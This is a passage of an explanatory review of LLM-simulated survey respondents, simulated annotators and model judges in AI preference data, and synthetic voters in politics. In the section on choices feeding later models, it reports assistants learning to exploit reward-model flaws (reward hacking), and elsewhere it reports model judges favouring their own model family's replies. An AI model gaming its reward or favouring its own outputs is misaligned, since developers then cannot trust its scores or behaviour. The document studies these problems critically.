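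The method still can't observe people who don't use X. Cerina and Duch accept in *The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll* that these people may vote differently from X users with the same profile. Also, nobody asked the sampled users how they would vote, so the errors in the model's labels remain unknown. They suggest collecting true answers for some users and using them to estimate each model's error, which would be a form of rectification.

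### When the human sample is biased

Rectification assumes that the human sample is random, and a biased sample can make the estimate worse. Suppose half the people invited to a survey respond. Support for a policy is 58% among those who respond and 42% among those who don't, so true support is 50%. Both groups have the same recorded traits, and the model gives 55% for each. Rectification adds the gap among respondents, 58 − 55 = 3 points, to the model's estimate, which raises it to 58%. This increases the error from 5 points to 8.

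Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, distinguish two errors that can arise when companies simulate their customers. The synthetic panel may contain the wrong mix of customers ("wrong WHO"), which reweighting can fix if every kind of customer is present. It may also give the wrong answers for a given kind of customer ("wrong WHAT"), which only human answers can fix.

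They propose three checks, from cheapest to most expensive:

- **Overlap.** Compare the traits of the synthetic customers with those of the real ones. If reweighting a panel of 10,000 leaves an effective sample of under 100, abandon it.
- **Agreement between models.** Have several models rank the customer groups. If the rank correlation between any two is below 0.5, abandon the panel.
- **Calibration.** Survey some real customers and measure how much their answers rise when the synthetic answers rise by one point. This slope should be between 0.5 and 1.5 in every group that matters.

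The first two checks can rule a panel out but can't justify trusting it, because models may agree on the same mistake. The slope doesn't detect a constant error. If every synthetic answer is two points too high, the slope is still 1, so a company should also compare the averages. Slopes from small groups are also noisy. In the paper's invented example, a survey of 200 customers gives one group a slope of 0.48, just below the cutoff, and a slightly different sample could easily have put it above.

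Their correction needs the human answers and a complete list of everyone invited, including those who did not respond. It also assumes that respondents and nonrespondents with the same recorded information would answer alike. In simulations where this was true, the bias stayed below 0.03 as long as the researchers had correctly modelled either who responds or what people answer. When responding depended on the answer itself, the bias was about 0.23, and intervals meant to contain the truth 95% of the time did so in at most 0.2% of runs.

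A company cannot calculate which situation it is in from the respondents' answers alone. Real polls have the same problem, though good records of who declined help to reduce it.

Tigre and Souto also found that their own earlier correction had never worked, because the term meant to correct the model's answers cancelled out exactly. The method had often looked successful because its accuracy came mostly from the average of the human answers. A fair test of any correction should therefore compare it with the estimate from the human sample alone.

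### Questions without human answers

Rectification is also impossible when nobody has answered the question. A company can't know *r* for a new question, so it can't tell in advance how many people it needs to ask. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) gives the example of a survey that asks about paying $4 more for an oat-milk latte and about banning gas stoves. A model might distinguish well between people on the first question and give nearly everyone the same answer on the second.

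If the company knew the correlations, it could divide its interviews efficiently. When two questions have equally varied answers, the number of people asked each one should be proportional to √(1 − *r*²). With correlations of 0.6 and 0, the company should assign 400 of 900 interviews to the first question and 500 to the second. Even a large difference in the model's usefulness changes the split only modestly, so an even split loses little precision when the correlations are unknown.

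Old human answers are another substitute. Jiang and colleagues took a weighted average of GPT-4o's answers and earlier human data, with weights chosen using one set of World Values Survey questions. On six other questions in the United States and China, the combination came closer to the human average than GPT-4o alone in 11 of 12 comparisons. But in China, the old answers alone were closer than the combination on all six.

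They also applied the method to the 2024 presidential election, using the 2020 results to choose the weight. The combination predicted 310 electoral votes for the Republicans, who won 312. GPT-4o alone predicted 319, and past results alone predicted 291. However, the weight on past results that best fitted 2020 was 0.90, and the researchers used 0.82, the lower end of its 95% interval, a choice they had not preregistered. The combination also got two states wrong, the same number as past results alone.

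## Simulated annotators in AI alignment data

Companies that build AI assistants collect opinions to use as training data, not to report them as pollsters do. The people who give these opinions, called annotators, usually choose the better of two replies to the same request. Developers call the recorded choices preference data. Language models now make many of these choices.

### From choices to rewards

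Training on preference data usually takes three steps:

1. Annotators read a request and two replies, and choose the better reply.
2. Developers train a reward model on these choices. It gives any reply a score, the reward, which should be higher for replies that annotators would choose.
3. Developers adjust the assistant so that its replies earn higher rewards.

The second step commonly relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that somebody prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

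P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

The gap is therefore the log-odds of the preference, ln(P / (1 − P)). If 60% of people prefer A, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If a simulated panel prefers A by 99 to 1, the gap is ln(99) = 4.6. A wins in both cases, but with the simulated panel the reward model scores a mild preference as if it were nearly certain.

This matters when two good qualities conflict. Suppose people prefer friendlier replies 60/40 and more accurate replies 90/10, while the panel prefers both 99/1, and the total reward is the sum of the rewards for the two qualities.

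| | People | Reward | Simulated panel | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendlier reply | 60/40 | 0.41 | 99/1 | 4.6 |
| More accurate reply | 90/10 | 2.20 | 99/1 | 4.6 |
| Predicted share choosing accuracy over friendliness | 86% | | 50% | |

Training an assistant on the panel's choices would not teach it to put accuracy first. This is a realistic danger because simulated answers often vary too little, as in the digital-twin studies.

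Human data can lose disagreement as well. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two data sets in which several people had judged each pair of replies. Annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other, mostly over matters of taste, such as length, or because the request was ambiguous. Reward models favoured one reply about as strongly on these pairs as on pairs where people agreed. Even when most annotators had called a pair a tie, one reward model gave its favoured reply a 66% chance of winning, compared with 79% where they agreed on a winner. A better reward model could still use the disagreement recorded in the individual human labels, but it could not recover any from a simulated panel that always gives the same answer.

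### How models replaced annotators

In 2022, the AI company Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares replies using a list of written principles. The model's choices, which became known as AI feedback, replace some of those made by people.

A year later, Dubois, Li and colleagues simulated the annotators themselves in *AlpacaFarm* (2023), so that researchers could test training methods before paying for human data. They built 13 simulated annotators from different OpenAI models and prompts. A thousand comparisons cost $6 to $12, compared with about $300 for crowdworkers. The simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, and a fourth person did so 66% of the time. When the team ranked eleven systems with simulated annotators and again with people, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98.

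A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as well but was much more consistent than they were. To imitate human variability, Dubois and colleagues mixed the 13 annotators and randomly reversed 25% of their choices for training. In the example above, this would turn the panel's 99/1 split into about 75/25 and lower both rewards from 4.6 to about 1.1. The overconfidence would shrink, but friendliness and accuracy would still get equal rewards, because random reversals don't depend on how divided people are.

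The human annotators were not a sample of the public either. Dubois and colleagues started with 34 crowdworkers and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' choices more than 70% of the time. This is a sensible way to find careful workers, but it also selects for people who share the researchers' taste.

Developers now also use models as judges to evaluate assistants by comparing or scoring their replies. Some give the judge a persona, or use a panel of personas, to represent groups who might disagree.

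### Applying a standard or representing people

Developers can make two different claims about a model that labels replies. One is that the model correctly applies a written standard, such as requiring a source for each statistic. Developers can test this claim against examples with known answers. They don't need data from a population, because the claim doesn't depend on how many people like the standard.

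The other claim is that the model's choices show what people prefer. This is a survey claim, so it matters which people it describes, how the researcher chose them, and whether the model does better than a simple baseline.

The choice of annotators can change the result considerably. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models by talking with them. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model came first among Americans under 35 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. The researchers work for Prolific, but these differences are between groups of people and don't depend on how well models simulate them.

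A model asked to estimate opinion can also slip into applying a standard. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic. Turning on a model's reasoning mode sometimes made the estimate worse. The model often stopped estimating how many people would object and started judging whether the comment met a definition of toxicity, which is a poor way to estimate opinion.

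### Model judges compared with people

The broadest recent comparison of human and model judges is *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). Human annotators compared 2,205 pairs of replies in seven languages, including English, Hindi and Yoruba, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, with ties allowed. Twelve model judges then did the same task.

The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human answer 68.8% of the time. Always giving the most common human answer would have scored 66.0%, so its skill against this baseline was only 0.08. The other eleven judges did no better than the baseline. Ties explain much of this weak performance, since annotators called a tie in 95% of safety comparisons and judges did so far less often. On a measure that gives equal weight to ties and to wins for either reply, nine judges beat the baseline, so their choices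 do carry information about the annotators' choices.

Adding judges didn't help. The five best agreed with one another more than with people (0.46 against 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and a majority vote among them did slightly worse than the best judge alone. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same answer and the annotator gave a different one. In more than half of these cases, the judges picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie. Agreement among judges is therefore poor evidence that people agree.

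Some errors were systematic:

- **Order.** Judges chose whichever reply came first, in both orders, in 15% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4%.
- **Length.** They chose the longer reply 64.9% of the time, and people did so 60.2% of the time.
- **Family.** In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with replies from its own model family, the judge favoured those replies by an extra 5 to 11 points.

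*Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses the problem that a judge might favour replies from its own model family because they are better. Mikhailov and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing each judge with annotators and unrelated judges. Some judges did not favour their own family, including a Llama model that slightly disfavoured its own replies.

Model judges and people also differ on formatting. In a small test in *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people chose headings and lists over plain prose 57% of the time, and four of five model judges did so 17 to 40 percentage points more often. The test had only 30 pairs, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but an assistant trained on such choices would learn to add lists that many readers don't want.

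Mikhailov and colleagues' benchmark has limits too. It relied on fifteen in-house annotators, with one person labelling each pair and another reviewing it, so it can't be used to measure how often people would have disagreed. The judge models are also older than the best models of late 2026.

### Personas as annotators

If a judge reflects some people better than others, an obvious remedy is to tell it whom to represent. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, using 23 open-weight models and 971 people's 43,402 ratings of how offensive, polite or intimate short texts were. Without a persona, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators.

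Personas improved the match for every group in models without instruction tuning. In tuned models, which developers normally use as judges, personas improved the match for some groups and worsened it for others. The table shows offensiveness ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Real difference from the average rating | Change in tuned models' ratings with the persona |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
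| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Women rated the texts almost exactly as the average annotator did, but the persona "woman" made models rate the texts as more offensive. The Black persona moved ratings in the right direction, but about 1.5 times as far as it should have. On the 0-to-1 similarity measure that Santurkar and colleagues used, similarity to Black annotators fell by 0.074, which can happen if ratings were already too high before the persona raised them. For Black women, it fell by 0.087. A developer who added these personas to a panel would have made it less representative.

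The study used ratings of single texts rather than choices between replies. Each text had only about six ratings, so a group's figures for any one text come from very few people. The averages over thousands of texts are more reliable.

In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test across countries. Five American and five mainland Chinese raters, all familiar with both cultures, scored 626 images of food, fashion and architecture from 1 to 5 on questions of taste. Scores were fairly consistent within each group, but the correlation between the two groups' scores was −0.12. Six model judges' scores differed from the American scores by 1.37 points on average and from the Chinese scores by 1.03.

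The judges rarely gave a 1 or a 2, so their ratings came closer to those of whichever group was more lenient. On the images that divided the groups, that was usually the Chinese group, which made even American models look as if they preferred Chinese taste. Lee and colleagues had deliberately included many such images, so another set could have produced a lean toward the American raters. Giving the judges an American persona reduced the lean toward the Chinese raters, but five of the six still rated closer to them on Chinese images.

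Reluctance to give low scores also appears in *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), which compared how model judges and representatives of five African communities rated the cultural fit of AI-generated stories. The representatives gave the Xichangana stories an average of 24.5, and the judges scored them 35 to 45 points higher. The human raters agreed poorly with one another on these stories, but that can't easily explain why the judges erred in one direction. The judges did much better on the Hausa stories, so their accuracy for one community is a poor guide to their accuracy for another.

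Simulated annotators sometimes overstate disagreement. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) compared simulated and real preferences on 78 design choices. The simulated preferences were usually more evenly divided, and their most popular option matched the real one in only 53% of tasks. Developers therefore can't correct a simulated panel simply by making it less confident.

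A person's past choices may predict their judgments better than demographics do. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gave models up to eight earlier judgments by one of 32 annotators, sometimes with that person's spoken explanations, and asked them to predict the person's next choice. Accuracy rose by up to 9.9 points over a judge without these examples, and explanations helped most. But annotators who departed from the consensus were harder to simulate, and they are the people a varied panel is meant to include.

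### Preferences that the choices leave out

Annotators can only choose among the replies they see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples from five countries, 15,000 people in all, and showed them replies written to express different values. Many people preferred replies that were traditional or religious, or that emphasised economic and physical security. But when 21 models wrote their own replies in English, almost all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

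On average, a set of four replies from one model contained a traditional one only 15% of the time. Even in a perfect sample, annotators who wanted a traditional reply could not choose one from the other sets, just as a tweet count limited to six parties could not register support for the Pirate Party.

The remedy was to ask one model to write four replies that represent diverse values, which raised the share of sets with a traditional reply to 60%. The model widens the options, and people still choose among them. The team also had GPT-4o classify the values in each reply, which is the first kind of claim, a model applying a written standard. They first checked that GPT-4o agreed with known labels 80% to 91% of the time.

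### No election day

Forecasters can check their predictions against the election result, but researchers have to check simulated choices against more human choices, because nothing comparable reveals which reply people really prefer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that even human choices may be poor evidence, because annotators often have no real preference on complex questions about values. A model could then match the labels perfectly and still not measure what people want. Companies can watch how people use a finished assistant, but its users are self-selected and don't see the replies it has learned not to give.

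Errors in labels also feed into the next model. A bad election forecast has little effect on the votes, but a bad label changes the assistant trained on it, which may later write replies or label data for its successor. Lee and colleagues warn that a judge's cultural bias can spread this way. Suppose people are indifferent to a style, but each round of training adds 0.2 to the log-odds that the next judge will choose it. The judge would choose it 55% of the time after one round and 73% after five. Lee and colleagues tested existing judges, not models trained on those judges' choices, so how fast real errors grow is still an open question.

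Scoring the new assistant with another model may not expose the problem. When Dubois and colleagues used GPT-4 both to choose between replies and to score the results, more intensive training seemed to do no harm. With people in both roles, scores rose and then fell as the assistant learned to exploit flaws in the reward model. The researchers think the fall occurred partly because human choices varied more, which made the reward model less accurate. Someone relying on GPT-4 alone would have trained the assistant for too long.

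### Cost, consistency and noisy raters

Defenders of simulated annotators can point out that the realistic alternative is often very little human data. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimated that a human preference example costs $1.30 and a synthetic one 1 to 2 cents. They trained three small models on each kind of data, with equal budgets. At budgets up to $1,000, synthetic data always did at least as well as human data. Human data caught up only at $13,000, when it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models on helpfulness and for none on summarising.

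These results don't isolate the effect of the simulated annotators, because models had also written the synthetic requests and replies. Another model scored the outcome, and model judges tend to share errors. The researchers checked the scoring model on 50 helpfulness comparisons that two of them had also judged. It agreed with one researcher 72% of the time and with the other 76%, while the two researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time. This supports using the model's scores to approximate these two researchers' judgments, but not those of the wider public.

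Human data can also be bad. Banerjee and colleagues trained models on preferences inferred from Reddit votes, and the models ended up worse than before. Consistency in simulated annotators can help too. In AlpacaFarm, people preferred an assistant's replies to a reference model's 44% of the time before the assistant was trained on annotators' choices. Training on GPT-4's choices raised this to 50%, about half the gain from training on human choices, which raised it to 55%. Training on the noisier simulated pool, which imitated human variability more faithfully, gave 43%.

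The statistical case for simulated annotators is that one person's label is a very noisy measure of a group's opinion. Amin and colleagues found that a single model estimate of how many women would call a comment toxic was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels. Many preference data sets have fewer labels than that for each pair. But averages of three to five labels are themselves inaccurate, typically off by 22 to 28 points when a group splits 60/40. The models' errors also grew for smaller and more specific groups, and averaging repeated answers from the same model barely reduced the errors.

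In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a judge matched the majority of human raters 72% of the time, while any two people agreed only 56% of the time. This comparison overstates the judge's performance because a majority is easier to match than an individual. If every question split people 60/40, two people would agree 52% of the time, but a judge that always picked the more popular answer would match the majority every time. A fairer test left out one person at a time. In 84% of cases, the judge agreed with the remaining raters at least as well as the omitted person did. The judge was therefore good at finding the common view, but this doesn't show that it could estimate how many people disagreed.

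A developer can also combine human and simulated labels. Banerjee and colleagues divided a $13,000 budget between human and synthetic data, and on average the mixtures did no better than the better source alone. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead chose which people to ask. They gave priority to one designated group and to individuals whom the simulated labels represented poorly. With human labels for 20% of comparisons, they predicted preferences better than with AI labels alone, closing 75% to 86% of the gap to training on people's true choices. The studies used different tasks and measures, but the contrast suggests that human labels help most where the simulated ones are wrong.

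## Policy and campaigns: predicting answers or asking people

AI developers use simulated opinions to train a product. Governments and political campaigns have begun to use them to choose policies and messages, and the people whose opinions they simulate will vote or live with the results. This raises the question of whether predicting what people would say, even accurately, can replace asking them.

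### Who sells and uses synthetic publics

Aaru, an American company, builds pools of simulated voters that a campaign can question about a candidate or an issue. Republicans are among its users, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Democrats seem warier of AI in general. In an industry survey that Axios cites, 64% of Republican consultants and 49% of Democratic ones used AI daily.

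Aaru also ran the simulation behind Heartland Forward's *Topline Results Maternal Health Poll* (2026), which put support for more federal funding to reduce maternal deaths at 78.8% without surveying anyone. In *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*, Weatherby and Recht write that Axios first covered the findings as ordinary public opinion and added an editor's note later. The poll aggregator 50+1 used the case to explain why it doesn't collect "synthetic polls".

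In Britain, Electric Twin sells a similar service. Its co-founder Ben Warner, once Boris Johnson's chief data adviser, suggests that government departments could use it to test policies and look for side effects. Government Transformation's *Permission to go* describes the service as 96% accurate and 100,000 times as fast as a survey. Warner also complains there that selling to the government is very hard, so his examples are more a sales pitch than evidence that departments use the service.

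The 96% is less impressive than it sounds. Greenbook's *Electric Twin*, a company profile, lists it as "up to 96% (1-MAE)", or 100% minus the mean absolute error. Suppose the answers to a question with five options split 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%. If the company averages the error over options, as Verasight does, someone who knew nothing and guessed 20% for every option would have an MAE of 12 points and score 88%.

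Outside researchers have also found close matches. *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a comparison of Electric Twin's answers with those of 7,755 people in Britain from seven online sampling services. None of the seven samples was a probability sample, so the study is better evidence that Electric Twin can imitate cheap online samples than that it represents the public.

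Some users claim much less for synthetic respondents. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public* describes Echo, a government app in which personas based on focus-group transcripts react to draft announcements. The team tried it on a draft about subsidies for raising low wages. A small-business owner persona objected to the cost, and a "critical intellectual" persona asked what would change once the three years of subsidies ended. GovTech Singapore calls such reactions "hypotheses, not conclusions" and wants officials to take them to focus groups with real people.

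The polling company Ipsos also thought its AI personas were most useful in early creative work. In Ipsos' *Marginal Moments*, on the 2024 British election, four out of five personas switched to a candidate from a party they had not previously preferred after reading statements by local candidates. Real voters are unlikely to switch so readily, partly because many never read such statements, whereas a persona's answer depends on whatever is in its prompt.

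### Accuracy on 30 policy issues

*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) tested about 30 models on the kind of question a government or campaign might ask. Each model answered 30 policy questions in the role of respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, an American survey with over 17,000 participants. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Average error in support | Largest error | Issues with the right majority |
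|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.2 points | 30.4 points | 25 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.0 points | 26.7 points | 26 of 30 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.2 points | 27.6 points | 25 of 30 |
| GPT-5 mini | 14.0 points | 61.2 points | 27 of 30 |
| Tulu 3 (8B) | 24.1 points | 56.5 points | 20 of 30 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the smallest average error of any model, but a politician relying on it would have been wrong about what most people wanted on five issues. GPT-5 mini predicted the majority view correctly more often, even though its average error was much larger. The researchers chose 2021 so that every model's training data would cover that year, so leakage may have inflated these scores. The models are well behind the best ones of late 2026.

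The models relied heavily on party stereotypes, and every one had a larger typical error for Republicans than for Democrats, a weakness that Smith also found in Pew's digital twins. The evidence on rare groups comes only from GPT-3.5 and is more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests. GPT-3.5's average error was 26.9 points for Black Republicans and 29.0 for white Republicans, so it was not larger for the rarer group. But the model predicted the majority view correctly on only 15 of 30 issues for Black Republicans, compared with 25 for white Republicans. Part of that gap may be due to chance, because the human sample included only 121 Black Republicans.

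### Whether a simulation can be a poll

Campaigns & Elections' *Synthetic Voters Aren’t Voters* (2026), by Allen Porter, imagines a campaign manager who asks a model, on the morning after a debate, what undecided voters now think. The answer may be right, Porter writes, but "no voter actually gave it". We can turn this objection into an argument with two premises:

1. A poll collects new information about what people think.
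2. A model adds no new information.
3. Therefore, a model cannot be a poll.

The first premise is true even of a poll that finds nothing new. If a president's approval rating has not changed for months, another poll may add little, but it would have shown a change if there had been one.

The second premise is ambiguous. A model can easily give a minister information the minister didn't have, such as an unnoticed pattern in old surveys, but it can't go beyond what its training data and prompt imply.

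If a simulator always gave exactly the figure a poll would have given, anyone who had its figure would learn nothing more from the poll's. The second premise therefore seems false for such a simulator.

But suppose a minister is caught lying, and the public might or might not forgive the lie. If the simulator's training data and prompt are the same in both cases, it will give the same estimate for both and be wrong in at least one. To be right in both, it would need input that varies with people's opinions, such as their posts, their searches or interviews with some of them. It would then be an unusual way of measuring opinion, and it would still require collecting new information.

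The argument therefore needs the narrower conclusion that a model can't replace a poll if its answer would stay the same when people's opinions changed. This applies to ordinary silicon samples, which is one reason they have trouble with recent events. They also did worse than polling averages in Verasight's test on the 2026 Senate races, where opinion is relatively easy to predict.

### What a perfect simulator would leave out

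Even a perfect simulator would not give people a say. Few people would agree to cancel elections even if it could predict every result, because an election gives the winner authority as well as showing who has more support.

A poll differs from an election, however, because most people never take part in a given poll, nobody has to act on the result, and a party testing slogans doesn't owe strangers a hearing. People's claim to be consulted is therefore a weak reason not to simulate a poll. It is a strong reason not to simulate a public consultation, where the people affected by a proposal can object to it, raise problems that officials haven't thought of, and expect a reply. Even if a simulator predicted all their objections, they would not have had a hearing.

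Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a professor at Syracuse University, raises a related worry in an interview for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026). Political leaders influence what the public thinks about. She fears that if they learn about the public from AI and reflect that picture back, the shared view of reality will have something artificial at its core.

Simulations also make it harder to hold officials to account. When an official defends a policy with a poll, critics can examine the questions and put them to other people. If the official uses a simulation instead, critics may have to take the official's or the vendor's word for the figure, even if it is correct. Publishing the model, prompts and settings would largely fix this, but people would still not have been asked for their views.

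Politicians don't always wait for such checks. In August 2026, Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass cited a new poll as evidence that her campaign was "gaining momentum". *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports on the fake figures and the mysterious company that shared and then retracted them. Traugott's *Reading the 2026 Polls* describes fake data in coverage of races in Wisconsin and Nevada. People can invent polls without a language model, but a real pollster can answer suspicion by producing records of interviews, which a company that sells simulations doesn't have.

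### The case for simulating anyway

Recht points out that pollsters already depend on models. They can't get truly random samples, so they adjust their results using assumptions about the electorate, and he thinks they could probably predict elections well from those assumptions alone. This makes polls and models less distinct, but a poll still depends on people's answers. If many Xbox users had changed their minds in 2012, the Xbox estimate would have moved despite its heavy adjustment, while a silicon sample would have stayed the same unless someone changed its inputs.

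Recht also argues that forecasting an election doesn't require talking to anyone, since many experts think presidential approval, economic growth and incumbency predict the result. He is right that a forecast should be judged by its accuracy, though approval ratings come from polls. Campaigns usually also need to know whose votes they could still win. In the Senate test, synthetic respondents were least accurate about people without firm party ties.

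The most practical defence of synthetic respondents is that a rough simulation may be better than no consultation. Warner recalls working on a government plan for green industry when officials had no survey data on many questions and no time to get any. Gilbert writes in *How AI can transform policymaking* (2026) that she has more than once watched "four blokes from the same school" create a policy overnight in Downing Street. Simulated objections might well have helped those groups.

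A simulation of public opinion would not have helped in Gilbert's most expensive example, because the people who understood the problem had already spoken up. In 2014, the Ministry of Justice began paying private companies to reduce reoffending, although the data took two years to arrive and could not show which company deserved the credit. Probation staff objected, but the ministry went ahead. Ending the contracts early cost £467 million.

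Her other example suits a simulation better. In 2022, the ministry told prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents", and government sources argued that such language had damaged public confidence. Gilbert found no poll on this. A model could have produced a figure in minutes, but nobody could have measured its error without human answers to compare it with.

*Using AI for Political Polling* argues for simulating groups too small to poll reliably, but the results for Black Republicans are discouraging. A sample of 121 real people has a margin of error of about 9 points, while GPT-3.5's average error was 27 points. A better model might be more accurate than a sample that small, but a researcher would need real answers from the group to find out.

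The defence works best for early drafts. An official can ignore a silly objection from a persona, while a good objection may prevent an embarrassing announcement. The persona doesn't need to represent anyone for this, provided that the official still consults real people afterwards.

### When parties may use simulated focus groups

*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of reasoning into rules for political parties. Under these rules, a party that runs a focus group to learn how people form and defend their views in conversation must use real people, whatever the stakes, because simulated participants tend to be too agreeable, drift away from their personas and leave out minority views. AI may only assist, for example by helping to write the discussion guide.

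A party may also use focus groups to compare messages or test how well a message persuades people after they hear it attacked. For these uses, the rules depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do.

| Stakes | Example | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Internal learning | Brainstorming | Personas from a prompt alone, or based on real data |
| Limited and reversible decisions | Scheduling | Personas based on real data, preferably corrected with human answers |
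| High stakes | Paid advertising | Personas corrected with human answers, then tests on real people before release |

The split between understanding people and comparing messages fits the evidence from experiments, where models ranked messages better than they estimated how large their effects were. But Novelli and colleagues derive their rules from known weaknesses of simulations, and have not tested whether parties that follow the rules make better decisions.

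In a worked example from Novelli and colleagues, an invented party simulates voters' reactions to three messages. Message A does best, B comes second and C attracts little interest. Real focus groups then respond most strongly to B, so the final check prevents a mistake. But C is apparently dropped before any real voter has seen it. Rejecting a message is a decision too, and Novelli and colleagues want simulations to inform decisions, never authorise them. A party could reduce the risk of rejecting a good message by occasionally testing a rejected one on real people.

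The researchers also worry that campaign staff who rely on simulations will lose the skill of interpreting real conversations, such as telling polite agreement from enthusiasm. They accept that cheap simulations might benefit some parties that have never run focus groups, since those parties have less to lose.

### Who can steer the answer

Tweet counts were easy to manipulate because they included any mentions from fake accounts. In the German data from 2009, the Greens had 8.0% of 102,666 mentions. About 3,900 more mentions of the party would have raised its share to 11.4%, which was its actual share of the six-party vote. That is roughly 100 tweets a day over the collection period, which ten supporters could have posted by hand.

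Whoever builds or commissions a silicon sample can steer it, although fake accounts can't join it. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same facts about 200 people in 100 random orders. Support for reducing police spending averaged 45.0% but ranged from 36.2% to 52.3%, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. By the earlier formula for the best of several results, someone who tried ten orders and kept the highest figure could expect about 50%. A campaign could therefore find a majority on either side without changing the question or the facts about the respondents.

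Choosing another model can have a similar effect. So can the choice of news in the prompt, which changed the answers in Morris and colleagues' tests. The company that trains the model can also change the answers, even unintentionally, when it releases an update.

Novelli and colleagues call the deliberate version "results shopping", in which a faction commissions simulations until one supports its position. Parties already leak findings from human focus groups selectively, but each new group takes time and money. Another simulation costs very little, and the discarded ones leave no public trace, unlike fake tweets, which outsiders can at least search for. The researchers therefore want parties to document each simulation, have separate teams commission and interpret it, and bring in outside auditors when the stakes are high.

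The researchers would also ban three uses outright: simulating another party's voters to design attacks on it, finding messages that discourage targeted groups from voting, and refining disinformation. The last two uses would be just as wrong with human focus groups. The first ban is harder to justify, because a truthful attack on an opponent's record is a normal part of a campaign. The researchers admit that all three bans would need someone to enforce them.

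Polls of real people can be manipulated too. Digital Watch's *Poll manipulation by AI threatens democratic accuracy, according to a new study* describes research at Dartmouth College in which AI-generated answers passed nearly all the checks that online surveys use. In several major polls before the 2024 American election, a few dozen such answers would have reversed the predicted outcome. Online polls that let people sign themselves up are the most vulnerable. Mailing invitations to randomly chosen addresses makes the attack much harder, because fake respondents can't sign themselves up.

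## Validation standards for synthetic respondents

The critics of Twitter forecasting also wrote rules for doing it better, and most of these rules apply to synthetic respondents with little change. Forecasters who followed them usually got less impressive results.

### The rules for Twitter forecasts

In 2011, Metaxas and colleagues set three standards for a forecasting method: it should be a clearly defined algorithm, account for the demographic differences between Twitter users and the population, and be explainable. A year later, Gayo-Avello published eight recommendations.

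| Recommendation | Who followed it |
|---|---|
| Forecast a future election | No study he had found; later Huberty and Cerina |
| Beat a simple baseline, such as re-electing incumbents | Few early studies tried; Huberty did and failed in 2012 |
| Define what counts as a vote, and defend the definition | Researchers still disagreed in 2017 |
| Check against the real result rather than polls | Most election studies |
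| Use methods suited to political language | The Irish and Dutch studies trained their own; most others used word lists |
| Remove propaganda, spam and fake accounts | No study he reviewed |
| Correct for who uses Twitter | Two early studies; later Cerina and Duch |
| Account for people who stay silent | No early study; Cerina in part |

The fifth recommendation came from a test on people who had announced their votes in 2008. O'Connor and colleagues had expected a word list's mistakes to cancel out over many tweets. But Gayo-Avello reports that a similar list was right 88.8% of the time when it marked somebody as an Obama voter, and only 17.7% of the time when it marked somebody as a McCain voter. Errors that differ this much between candidates don't cancel out. He also doubted that the last recommendation, to correct for self-selection, could ever be met with Twitter data alone.

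The rules on fake accounts and demographics are easier to follow with a silicon sample, but the method is harder to explain. Because nobody can read a language model the way they can read a list of positive and negative words, researchers have to test its answers to show that it can be trusted.

### What professional bodies ask for

The most detailed guidance comes from a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for American pollsters. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, rate synthetic responses as the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys. They want researchers to test four things:

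- validity, or whether the answers are about the right thing and make sense (a synthetic 65-year-old woman should not report taking birth control)
- performance, or how accurate the answers are
- sensitivity, or whether a small change of prompt or model changes the result
- reliability, or whether the same procedure gives the same result again

The task force sets no general pass marks, but it wants researchers to choose their own before they start using a tool.

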